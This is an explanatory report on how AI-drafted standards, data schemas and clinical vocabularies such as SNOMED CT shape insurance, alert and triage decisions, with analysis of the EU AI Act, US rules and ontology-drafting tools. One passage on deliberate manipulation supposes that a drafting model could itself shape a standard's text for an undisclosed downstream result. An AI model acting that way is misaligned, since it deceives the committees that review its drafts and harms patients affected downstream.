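# How AI That Helps Write Standards and Data Models Influences Clinical, Financial and Legal Systems

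## How a line in a standard comes to govern decisions about people

People who write technical standards, medical vocabularies, data formats and regulations have begun to draft them with language models, which are AI systems that produce text or code in reply to instructions. Hospitals, insurers, banks, courts and government agencies build software that follows these documents to pay claims, raise alerts and sort people into groups. A model's wording can therefore affect decisions at an institution that has never used the model. This can happen even where laws that classify AI by purpose treat the drafting as low-risk clerical help. No AI-drafted standard is old enough to show effects over decades, so the evidence on how long wording choices last comes from standards that people wrote.

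### Standards, schemas, ontologies and terminologies

A technical standard is a published specification that many organisations agree to follow, or have to follow. ISO 8601, for example, puts the year first in a date, then the month, then the day, so 2026-04-03 means 3 April everywhere, whereas 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Internet Engineering Task Force develop standards. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes such bodies as voluntary organisations that work by rules and seek consensus among many interested parties.

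A schema, or data model, is a formal description of which facts a system can record, in what form, and how they relate. A simple schema for diagnoses might have fields only for patient number, date and diagnosis code. Because it has no field for "suspected", a doctor who suspects a disease must either enter it as a diagnosis or leave it out.

An ontology is a set of defined concepts and logical relations between them that software can use to draw conclusions. SNOMED International's *Subsumption*, a technical guide, gives the example that viral pneumonia "is a" infectious disease. A program can use that link to conclude that a patient with viral pneumonia has an infectious disease, although nobody entered that in the record.

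A clinical terminology is a coded vocabulary for health records. In SNOMED CT, the most comprehensive one, the code 22298006 means myocardial infarction (heart attack). *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports over 378,000 concepts in the international edition, 1.33 million relationships between them, and use in over 80 countries. SNOMED CT is also a kind of ontology, because its concepts have logical definitions.

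The terminology and the schema serve different purposes, and a reader needs both to interpret the data. SNOMED International's *Terminology / Information Model Boundary Issues* warns analysts that a code for heart disease in a record does not establish that the patient has heart disease. The code might be in a field for family history, for example.

Most of what follows depends on the "is a" link, which means that a concept has every defining characteristic of its parent plus at least one of its own. SNOMED International's *Get and test concept subtypes and supertypes* explains that these links chain together, so a concept belongs under its parent, its parent's parents, and so on up to the root of the vocabulary.

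### One code, from definition to decision

Take an invented disease, Tarn syndrome, which runs in families, loosens the joints and weakens the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery.

1. An editor at a standards body creates a concept for it, with an identifier (say 9001), a name and a few synonyms.
2. The editor chooses its parents. Tarn syndrome belongs under both "disorder of joint" and "disorder of aorta". The medical description opens with the joints, and the editor enters only the first.
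3. A health insurer's committee decides which conditions qualify a patient for a yearly scan of the aorta. Instead of naming every disease, it writes "disorder of aorta, and everything beneath it".
4. A software company loads the vocabulary and the committee's list into its record system. It reuses the list for a safety alert, which should warn doctors off a drug that is dangerous to people with a weak aorta.
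5. A doctor diagnoses Tarn syndrome, correctly enters 9001, and prescribes the drug. The software checks whether 9001 sits anywhere beneath "disorder of aorta", finds that it does not, and shows no alert. A month later the clinic bills for a scan. The insurer's software runs the same check and refuses the claim.

With the right parent, the alert fires and the insurer pays. If the editor had also filed the disease under, say, "disorder of kidney", Tarn patients would also appear on every list of people with kidney disease. Nobody after step 2 made a mistake, since the doctor entered the right diagnosis, the committee's rule was sensible, and the software worked as designed. The decision at step 5 is a table lookup that involves no AI, and it would have run the same way if a language model had suggested the parent at step 2.

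Committees have a good reason to write rules like the one in step 3. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* cites a comparison across ten conditions in which lists built from the hierarchy needed a median of 3 concepts, while lists that named each code needed 78. The shorter lists were also faster to build. But using the hierarchy gives whoever maintains it partial control over who is on the list.

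Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, calculated how 407 missing parent links and 48 wrong ones each changed searches over the US health records of about 7 million people. Medical or terminology experts had confirmed all of these faults. "Osteoarthritis of knee" lacked the parent "arthritis of knee", so a search for knee arthritis found 47,552 patients instead of 660,907. SNOMED CT also wrongly listed "dissection of cerebral artery" (a tear in the artery's wall) under "dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery", so a search for the aneurysm returned 345 patients, of whom only 5 belonged there.

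The error mostly affects searches for categories close to it. Averaged over "arthritis of knee" and all the broader categories above it, searches still found 87% of the right patients, because a broad category covers many other patients and often still includes the affected ones through another parent category. Hao and colleagues tested searches for single concepts, not clinical care, so their figures show how many people a rule built on one of these categories would miss, but not how many of them would be harmed.

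*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert that malfunctioned at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the hospital's record system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts kept firing and the total number of alerts fell only slowly. An investigator noticed the problem by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system to others. The team estimated that 9,774 alerts were missed, though one patient can account for several. The code was the hospital's own, not part of a published standard, but the mechanism is the same.

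Insurance claims fail in a similar way to the invented example, except that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, lists each qualifying diagnosis code individually. The codes come from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. The Texas Medical Association (2018) reported that an update had replaced a single code for a breast lump with a dozen more specific ones, and that Medicare's lists for mammograms and breast biopsies left out the new codes. Medicare's contractors denied claims that used them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, scheduled a correction but did not require its contractors to reprocess the denied claims. The Texas contractor agreed to do so after the association intervened.

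### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most standards are voluntary when they are published. They gain force later, in several ways, often without the involvement of the people who drafted them.

The clearest route is citation in law. Under HIPAA, a US health-data law, the health department adopted ICD-10 and other code sets for all the transactions the law covers, according to CMS's *Code Sets Overview*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical data code sets* (2011) requires insurers and care providers to use the codes "valid at the time the health care is furnished". This wording lets a newly added code take legal effect without a new regulation, so the maintainer of the codes in effect writes a small part of the law with each update.

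In Europe, standards gain legal force less directly. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The manufacturer may prove compliance some other way, but EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, calls these standards the main route to CE certification in practice. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that such standards form part of EU law once EU legislation incorporates them, and that the public should have free access to them.

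Public money also gets standards adopted. The United States once paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, and *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* notes that SNOMED CT was among the conditions for the payments. A government has much the same effect when it buys only products that follow a given standard. The International Chamber of Commerce recommends this practice, partly because it steers small companies, which often take no part in writing standards, towards a common approach. With certification, an outside auditor checks whether a company follows the standard, and customers can then require the certificate in their contracts.

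A contract can also directly require people to apply a code list. CMS's *International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision (ICD-10) and Other Coding Revisions* (2026) instructs the private companies that process Medicare claims to add certain diagnosis codes to certain coverage lists, and describes this as technical direction under their contracts. CMS states that the update doesn't change policy, but it determines whether Medicare pays for a patient whose code was missing. The companies don't have to search for claims they wrongly denied, but they must adjust any that someone brings to their attention.

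The last route is through software and requires no lawyer. When software depends on a vocabulary, its users follow that vocabulary even if they have never heard of it. SNOMED International lists decision-support and reporting tools from Epic, a large vendor of record systems, among the products that rely on its "is a" links. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an outside drug-classification service broke down after a restart and began to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. For 19 days the hospital's system urged doctors to prescribe antiplatelet drugs to heart patients who already took them, producing about 69,600 more alerts than normal. The extra alerts were conspicuous and users complained almost at once, but a term missing its parent in the vocabulary produces no alerts for users to notice.

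Many voluntary texts never harden in any of these ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) makes this point about AI policy, where voluntary frameworks can stand for years without enforceable penalties. Texts that do harden can persist through lock-in, in which users keep a choice because leaving it would burden them more than keeping it.

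### Second-order influence and its four forms

Second-order influence is an AI system's effect on decisions it takes no part in, through a standard, schema or rule it helped to write. A model that estimates a risk from a patient's record directly influences that patient's care, while a model that proposed the parent of Tarn syndrome has second-order influence. That influence reaches every downstream system, meaning every system that uses the vocabulary to make or support decisions.

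It can take four forms, which call for different remedies. An **error** is content that is present and wrong, like the cerebral artery link above. Errors also get into lists built on a vocabulary. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of drug alerts that fired wrongly or failed to fire. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some by which the drug does not reach the whole body. A reader with enough medical knowledge can catch an error in the text.

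An **omission** is content that should be there but is not, such as the breast-lump codes. Reviewers find omissions harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to object to. Hao and colleagues give some idea of the scale. An automated method had suggested 3,228 missing links in SNOMED CT, and an expert who checked a random 100 of them found that 89 were real.

A **contestable choice of category** can be judged right or wrong only once somebody has fixed its purpose. Gestational diabetes, which arises in pregnancy, is an example. In February 2021 England's health service used a risk model called QCovid to find people who should shield from Covid-19, and some women who had once had gestational diabetes received letters telling them to shield. Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021) quotes the agency responsible as saying that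 coded records may have marked some of these women as diabetic. But the agency also defended including many of them, and a history of gestational diabetes does raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. Women on the list were advised to stay at home and got earlier access to a vaccine, so even they could reasonably disagree about whether they wanted the label. This is not a case of second-order influence, because QCovid took part in the decision, but it shows how much the boundary of "diabetes" can affect people. If a language model sets that boundary in a draft, a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will approve it.

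**Deliberate manipulation** means shaping the text to get an undisclosed downstream result. When a language model helps with the drafting, the manipulator could be the person who writes its instructions, the company that trains it, or conceivably the model itself. The nearest thing to evidence concerns people. The International Chamber of Commerce writes that some participants use the drafting of AI standards to promote their own policy or trade agendas, but this is ordinary lobbying and the paper names no case. A manipulated line can look identical to an honest error, so proof of intent has to come from outside the text, for example from the instructions someone gave the model.

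### What would count as evidence

A convincing case of second-order influence needs a record that a model wrote the text, proof that a standards body or agency adopted it, and a downstream outcome that changed as a result.

Tracing a change to a rule can be hard even within one hospital, with full access to its systems. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, an alert for lead tests in two-year-olds stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011. Staff had to log every rule change by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but a software fault had scrambled the order of events. Investigators restored old backup tapes and found that two stray conditions, about sex and smoking, had blocked the rule. They never established why anyone had added them. A line in an international vocabulary may pass through many more hands, and a sentence pasted from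 a chatbot carries no mark of where it came from.

Showing that a model's wording was adopted requires the published edition with that wording still in it, and preferably a named system that loaded that edition. A draft is weak evidence because editors often reject or rewrite drafts.

For the third part, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Hao and colleagues calculated each search with and without the faulty link, and the Boston team projected how often an alert should have fired. The comparison also has to rule out other causes. Pulse's *GPs asked to review Down's patients amid new shielding coding error* reported that some women were added to the shielding list as having Down's syndrome when they were carrying a fetus with it. The vocabulary had a suitable code, but someone had entered the wrong one in the women's records. An investigator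 who looked only at the outcome could easily have blamed the standard.

Few cases document all three parts. The person who drafted the text has the chat history, the standards body has the minutes and the published edition, and the hospital or insurer has the records of its decisions, which privacy rules often keep outsiders from seeing.

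## How the EU AI Act and US rules classify a model that drafts a standard

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks competently. A model that drafts a data standard fits this scheme badly because any harm appears later, in a system that somebody else built.

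In a hypothetical case, a standards body uses a chatbot to draft a schema for emergency departments. The draft requires a pain score from 0 to 10 and has no way to record that staff could not assess pain. The committee approves it. Some patients with dementia or a recent stroke cannot give a score, so nurses enter 0 because the form will not close without a number. Two years later, a software company trains an AI system on these records to rank arriving patients by urgency. A hospital buys the system, which treats 0 as "no pain" and places such patients too far down the queue.

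This is a favourable case for the law because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The insurer's check in the Tarn syndrome example would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because it is ordinary software that looks up an entry in a table people wrote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, which not every automated decision-making system does.

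In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the Act | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 |
| Marking and labelling of AI output (Article 50) | The chatbot's provider, and organisations that publish its output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market |
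| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including triage | Mainly the system's provider | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, including medical devices | Mainly the system's provider | 2 August 2028 |

The triage company therefore has no high-risk duties yet. If it sells its system before the relevant date, the duties will apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

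### Intended purpose and the high-risk list

Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition did not change in July. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it in a marked-up copy of the Act. A chatbot's maker will usually describe it as a general assistant for writing, coding and research. The definition does not cover how hospitals later use a customer's finished schema.

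Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, one of the two routes to high-risk status covers products, and safety components of products, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product law. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The chatbot is not part of the triage system because the company adopted only the schema.

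The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list does not include drafting standards, schemas or legislation. The closest entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of draft examples, includes a system that drafts judgments. Drafting a statute or technical standard does not involve deciding a concrete case, and none of the examples covers it.

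The European Commission places AI that transcribes court hearings outside the high-risk category because its purpose is limited to transcription. The transcripts may later become evidence, and the Commission accepts that mistakes in them could affect people's fundamental rights. The same reasoning would exclude a chatbot that drafts a schema for triage, because the schema is at least as far from the triage decision as a transcript is from the verdict.

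Another example slightly supports the opposite conclusion. If one system extracts facts from claims, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision, the Commission would assess those functions together because their joint output may influence the judgment. But those functions are parts of a single product, whereas the chatbot and the triage system have different makers, and neither needs to know about the other.

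Article 6 also exempts some systems listed in Annex III if they pose no significant risk of harm. Examples are systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The chatbot does not need it, since schema drafting is not on the list. The Commission can add uses by delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas and only where the risk is comparable to that of uses already listed. If it added schema drafting, the maker could argue that the chatbot only does preparatory work for triage. That argument looks weak for the pain field, which materially influences the ranking of some patients. But the maker would initially judge this itself, document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

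The chatbot may be classified as high-risk because of uses unrelated to the schema. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. The maker would then have to carry out risk management and prepare documentation for uses such as sorting job applicants, but that work would probably not examine how the chatbot defines a pain score. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

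### What the triage company must check

Article 10, which governs the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems, is probably the provision closest to the schema. Providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The Omnibus moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias out of this article but left both duties in place.

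A careful company would write down "0 means the patient reported no pain", ask some nurses whether that is true, and find the problem within a day. But a less careful company could copy the schema's own definition, "pain intensity, 0 to 10", into its documentation and formally have stated an assumption too. Article 10 also requires the company to consider where the data came from, but this refers to the hospitals that collected the records. It does not require the company to find out who or what wrote the field's definition.

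Under the current text of the Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used or integrated in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name and made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported both changes during the negotiations.

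The Act defines neither "component" nor "tool", so a schema might count as either. But its supplier would be the standards body, and the chatbot's maker supplied nothing to the triage system. The article also exempts third parties that make tools and components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. HL7, which develops standards for health data, publishes its widely used FHIR format under terms that waive its rights, so a schema released in the same way would probably be exempt. SNOMED CT requires a licence agreement, so it might not be exempt. Where the duty applies, the triage company could ask how the schema was drafted, but it could also comply without asking.

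CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. The schema is an example. In this transaction, the standards body is just a user of a writing tool. It would become a provider of high-risk AI only if it changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and drafting a schema is not such a purpose.

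### Labels on AI text

Two duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act might at least show that a model helped draft a standard. One requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect its origin. The four-month delay for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that it never covered the other transparency duties. According to the law firm COBALT, providers can draw on Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice for marking. But a mark in a file's metadata disappears when an editor pastes the text into another document. A statistical watermark, a faint pattern in the choice of words, needs more text than a one-line field definition provides.

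The other duty falls on whoever publishes the text. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. A government notice about hospital waiting times would qualify. A schema is less likely to qualify, since nearly all its readers are programmers.

The exemption probably makes that question irrelevant in practice. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Standards bodies ordinarily meet both conditions, because a committee reviews each draft and the body publishes it under its own name. In the test case, the committee reviewed the pain field but did not notice what was missing. The exemption would still apply, because Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be.

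### The model's developer

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also explain the model's abilities and limits to downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that intend to integrate the model itself into their own AI systems. The standards body used a chatbot and the triage company integrated a schema, so neither is entitled to this information, even though the triage company's patients bear the consequences of the model's omission.

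Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. Its definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, includes actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". In principle, this could describe a model that introduces the same flaw into many standards. One bad field in one schema would hardly qualify, and a developer would need evidence of a pattern of flaws before it could assess that pattern. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must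 also look for other risks, but the code does not single out errors in technical standards.

The same article obliges these developers to track and report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes a malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, which is about as close as the Act comes to covering second-order influence. It is debatable whether a missing option in a draft counts as a malfunction. The more practical problem is that the developer would have no way to learn about the hospital's queue.

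It can also be unclear whether a fault belongs to the model or to the system around it, which matters because Articles 53 and 55 bind the model's developer, while the marking duty in Article 50 binds the system's provider. Suppose the option was missing because a chatbot company had added the instruction "keep forms short" to a model it licensed from someone else. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) would place that fault in the system. It defines a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface. Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as academic papers, and traced most official definitions to texts by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's unclear wording had thus spread into laws and standards,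 and they found that its later revisions had made the ambiguity worse.

### When a harmonised standard counts as compliance

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, as other products already do. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and it starts once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

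A harmonised standard could allow a company to satisfy Article 10 by documenting each data field as its source schema defines it. The triage company could then copy "pain intensity, 0 to 10" into its files and be presumed to comply, and an authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong. If a language model had suggested this rule to the committee, it would have weakened the check most likely to catch the problem with the pain field. The Act does not specifically require a standards body to disclose or test such a suggestion.

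This has not happened, partly because the standards are late. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, report that the full set of harmonised standards was still unpublished after its deadline. In the meantime, they built their own vocabulary of AI risks from the Act and from ISO and IEC standards they thought likely to be adopted. They warn that terms in the coming European standards may not fully match those in the Act. They also describe the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, a separate vocabulary of 444 AI concepts that its developers built using both manual work and language models. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The European Union has instructed the Commission to request further standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, so the amount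 of text that carries this presumption is likely to grow.

### The US federal test and a California law

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people a way to appeal.

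If a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs bought the triage system, its output would be a principal basis for deciding who sees a doctor first. The memorandum also presumes that AI used to assess patients' risk is high-impact. The impact assessment must consider whether the data are good enough and appropriate for the purpose, so the department would have roughly the same chance to catch the problem with the pain field as a European company has under Article 10. The drafting chatbot would not be classed as high-impact, because it produced a schema, which is not a principal basis for deciding a patient's place in the queue.

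The OMB test is broader than Annex III in that it covers actions as well as decisions about individuals, and issuing a regulation is an action with binding legal effect. If an agency drafted a rule with a chatbot and adopted the text almost unchanged, someone could reasonably argue that the chatbot's output was a principal basis for the rule. The agency would probably reply that the basis was its officials' judgement and that the draft was a convenience. Because agencies classify their own uses of AI, that reply would usually prevail.

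California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. This wording includes ordinary software, so the law, unlike the AI Act, can cover a table lookup. The tool must take into account the patient's medical history and circumstances, and only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary.

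That rule could have helped the patient with Tarn syndrome. A doctor who reviewed the refused scan would probably know that the disease weakens the aorta, whatever the vocabulary's hierarchy contained. But an insurer might describe the refusal as a coding problem rather than a judgement of medical necessity, and then the doctor would never see it. The statute places duties on the insurer and does not cover the people or models that wrote the codes.

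### Judging AI by its immediate use

There is a good case for regulating this way. A chatbot's maker can state what its product is for but cannot know which of its customers' documents will end up in hospital software. If drafting became high-risk whenever somebody might later rely on the text, much professional writing would qualify, including building specifications and medicine leaflets. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, already considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and sees the Omnibus as buying time without fixing them. Extending those demands to writing tools would make that criticism much harder to answer.

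Use-based tiers also leave responsibility with the organisation best placed to find the fault. The triage company knows what its system is for and can test it on real patients. It has to do this whether a model or a committee member left out the option, and the omission affects patients the same way in either case.

In the test case, though, the adopter's position is worse than this suggests, because a flaw in a schema can remove the information that a downstream test would need. The company could compare its rankings with what later happened to patients and notice that people with dementia often deteriorated while they waited. To find the cause, it would have to separate the zeros that mean "no pain" from the zeros that mean "nobody could tell", but the schema gave nurses no way to record the difference. Other fields, such as the diagnosis, might serve as a substitute, but only once somebody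 suspected the pain score.

Leaving it to adopters also means each one repeats the work. A company that finds the flaw can correct its own system, while its competitors keep using the old field. Hospitals that use the schema for simple reports or fixed rules have no duty under the Act to check for the flaw, because their software is not AI.

The strength of these objections depends on what one wants the law to fix. People also leave options out of forms, and a special duty on AI drafting would miss those omissions. An AI-specific rule would be easier to justify if models produced more text than committees can properly review, or led separate committees to make the same mistake. Some proposals would instead set the level of scrutiny by how many systems depend on a text. In the test case, only the standards body could add "could not assess" for every hospital at once, and none of these laws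 requires it to go back and check the field.

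## Language models that write terms for biomedical ontologies

The editors of many biomedical ontologies work publicly on GitHub, a website where people share files and review each other's changes. Anyone can therefore look up what a language model proposed for such an ontology and what the editors did with the proposal, which is rare for a technical standard.

### What an entry contains and who uses it

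*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos et al., 2024) reproduces an entry from the Cell Ontology, a catalogue of cell types. The entry is for the mitral cell, a nerve cell that carries smell signals. It has an identifier (CL:1001502), a label ("mitral cell") and, for human readers, a written definition that describes which cells the mitral cell connects to. It also has two logical relations, used mostly by software. The first classifies the mitral cell as an interneuron, and the second places its cell body in a particular layer of the olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that processes smell. That layer is a term in another ontology, Uberon, which covers anatomy.

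Gene databases use the Gene Ontology to record what each gene does, so a researcher can search for all the genes involved in DNA repair without knowing their names. Mondo classifies diseases. The Human Phenotype Ontology lists signs and symptoms, and doctors who suspect a rare disease can use it to code a patient's signs. Diagnostic software then ranks diseases by how well their recorded signs match the patient's. It often uses the ontology's hierarchy to judge how close two signs are, so a sign placed under the wrong parent can lower the correct disease's rank.

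In *AI guided curation workflows*, Mungall (2024) counted more than 1,000 ontologies with over 14 million terms. Editors enter most of these terms by hand and keep revising them as the science changes, so they have good reason to want help.

### How DRAGON-AI completes a term

DRAGON-AI is a program that takes part of an ontology entry, often just the label, and drafts the rest. Toro and colleagues first described it in a preprint in December 2023. Their worked example is "hydroxyprolinuria", which means too much of the amino acid hydroxyproline in the urine.

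1. In advance, the program turns every existing term into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It also replaces codes like CL:1001502 with readable names like MitralCell, because language models tend to invent codes.
2. An editor types "hydroxyprolinuria", and the program retrieves similar terms, ten by default. One is "cystathioninuria", an excess of a different substance in the urine. The program deliberately varies the selection, so it also picks up hydroxyproline itself from an ontology of chemicals.
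3. If the editor wants, the program also retrieves passages from GitHub discussions in which people requested or argued about related terms.
4. The program writes a prompt that presents the retrieved terms as solved examples. For the label "cystathioninuria", the solution is a short definition and the parent "aminoaciduria". The new label comes with an instruction to fill in what is missing.
5. The language model returns a completed entry. The program deletes any relation to a term that does not exist and gives the rest to the editor.

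The solved examples keep new entries consistent with old ones, but they can also carry over old errors. If an editor gave cystathioninuria too broad a parent, the model will probably give hydroxyprolinuria the same one. Toro and colleagues acknowledge that older terms can be poor examples, and they planned to let users favour newer ones. The final clean-up removes the most obvious mistakes, so every wrong relation that reaches the editor points to a real term and looks plausible.

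### Scores against a reasoner and human editors

Toro and colleagues tested the program on ten ontologies: the Cell Ontology, Uberon, the Gene Ontology, Mondo, the human and mammalian phenotype ontologies, and four that cover food, the environment, biomedical investigations and biological attributes. They took 50 recent terms from each (40 from Uberon), hid part of each entry and had three language models fill it in. Nearly all the terms were newer than the two GPT models' training data, so those models could not have memorised them.

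The researchers compared each proposed relation with what the ontology already contained. Twenty-four ontology editors and curators rated definitions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable, without knowing whether a model or a person had written them.

| Source of the draft | Proposed parents that matched the ontology | Existing parents found | Accuracy of definitions | Overall score of definitions |
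|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 50% | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 42% | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| Nous-Hermes 13B | 73% | 35% | 3.78 | 3.39 |
| Logical reasoner | 100% | 34% | – | – |
| Human editors | – | – | 4.33 | 4.07 |

A reasoner is a program that derives new relations from the ones people have already entered. If an editor defines bacterial pneumonia as a pneumonia caused by bacteria, the reasoner can file it under bacterial infections. Its score in the table is perfect by definition, because all ten projects already use reasoners to build their releases. It found only a third of the parents because it can't place a term until someone has written the logic for it.

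GPT-4's 89% precision also needs careful interpretation. Some proposals counted as wrong were reasonable alternatives or correct links that the ontology lacked. However, a parent that was correct but too general earned partial credit, and the shortfall counted as a missed link rather than a wrong one. If a model filed Tarn syndrome only under "disease", its precision would hardly fall, but the drug alert would still not fire.

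These scores come from June 2023 versions of GPT, and current models would almost certainly do better. Even with the 2023 version of GPT-4, adding the GitHub discussions as context raised the accuracy of its definitions on three ontologies from 4.04 to 4.24, compared with 4.44 for the human definitions.

### Why the reviewer's own field matters

The paper's most useful result is that the more confident evaluators were in their judgements, the more they favoured the human definitions over the model's. They could rate their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. When confidence was lowest, they scored the two kinds of definition about the same. The correlation between confidence and the gap in scores was 0.973, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Toro and colleagues informally call this pattern the "gaslighting effect", because several evaluators had remarked that the AI seemed to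 be gaslighting them.

The correlation is probably that high partly because it compares averages at a few confidence levels, which hides the scatter between individual ratings. The paper also sometimes treats confidence and knowledge as interchangeable, although they are different. The evaluators came from the community that maintains these ontologies, so the most confident ones may have recognised some of the human definitions. An experiment with newly written human definitions could rule that out. The basic finding is still easy to believe, because an evaluator has to know the right enzyme to notice that a definition names the wrong one.

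The Mondo disease ontology covers all of medicine, so each of its editors is a generalist for most of it. When an editor who knows ontologies well but kidneys poorly approves a definition of a rare kidney disease, the approval is good evidence that the definition is formatted correctly but weak evidence that it is medically accurate. A second reviewer with the same background would add little. A project could ask reviewers to record their confidence and send the doubtful entries to a specialist, but the software was supposed to save specialists' time.

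### From single terms to a whole ontology

Few researchers have studied how people and models work together on ontologies. Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón (2025), in *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering*, reviewed 36 peer-reviewed papers published up to May 2025. By their count, only five studies explicitly gave people a part in the work itself, though several others used experts to grade the results. They split the papers into 49 task-level studies, 14 of which reported no explicit experimental evaluation. They identified only one paper that explicitly addressed maintenance, meaning corrections and updates to an existing ontology, which is much of an editor's job.

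In *Leveraging LLMs for Collaborative Ontology Engineering in Parkinson Disease Monitoring and Alerting*, Bouchouras, Doumanas and colleagues (2026) had people and language models work together on an ontology for software that follows Parkinson's patients through wearable sensors and detects events such as falls and missed doses. They used an existing ontology with 41 classes, or concepts, as a reference.

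With a single prompt, ChatGPT-4 produced nine classes, five of which matched the reference. Splitting the job into two prompts gave six classes and four matches. In a third procedure, people and the model took turns drafting, comparing and revising. Google's Gemini (then called Bard) did best at this, with 50 classes and 19 matches, or 46% of the reference.

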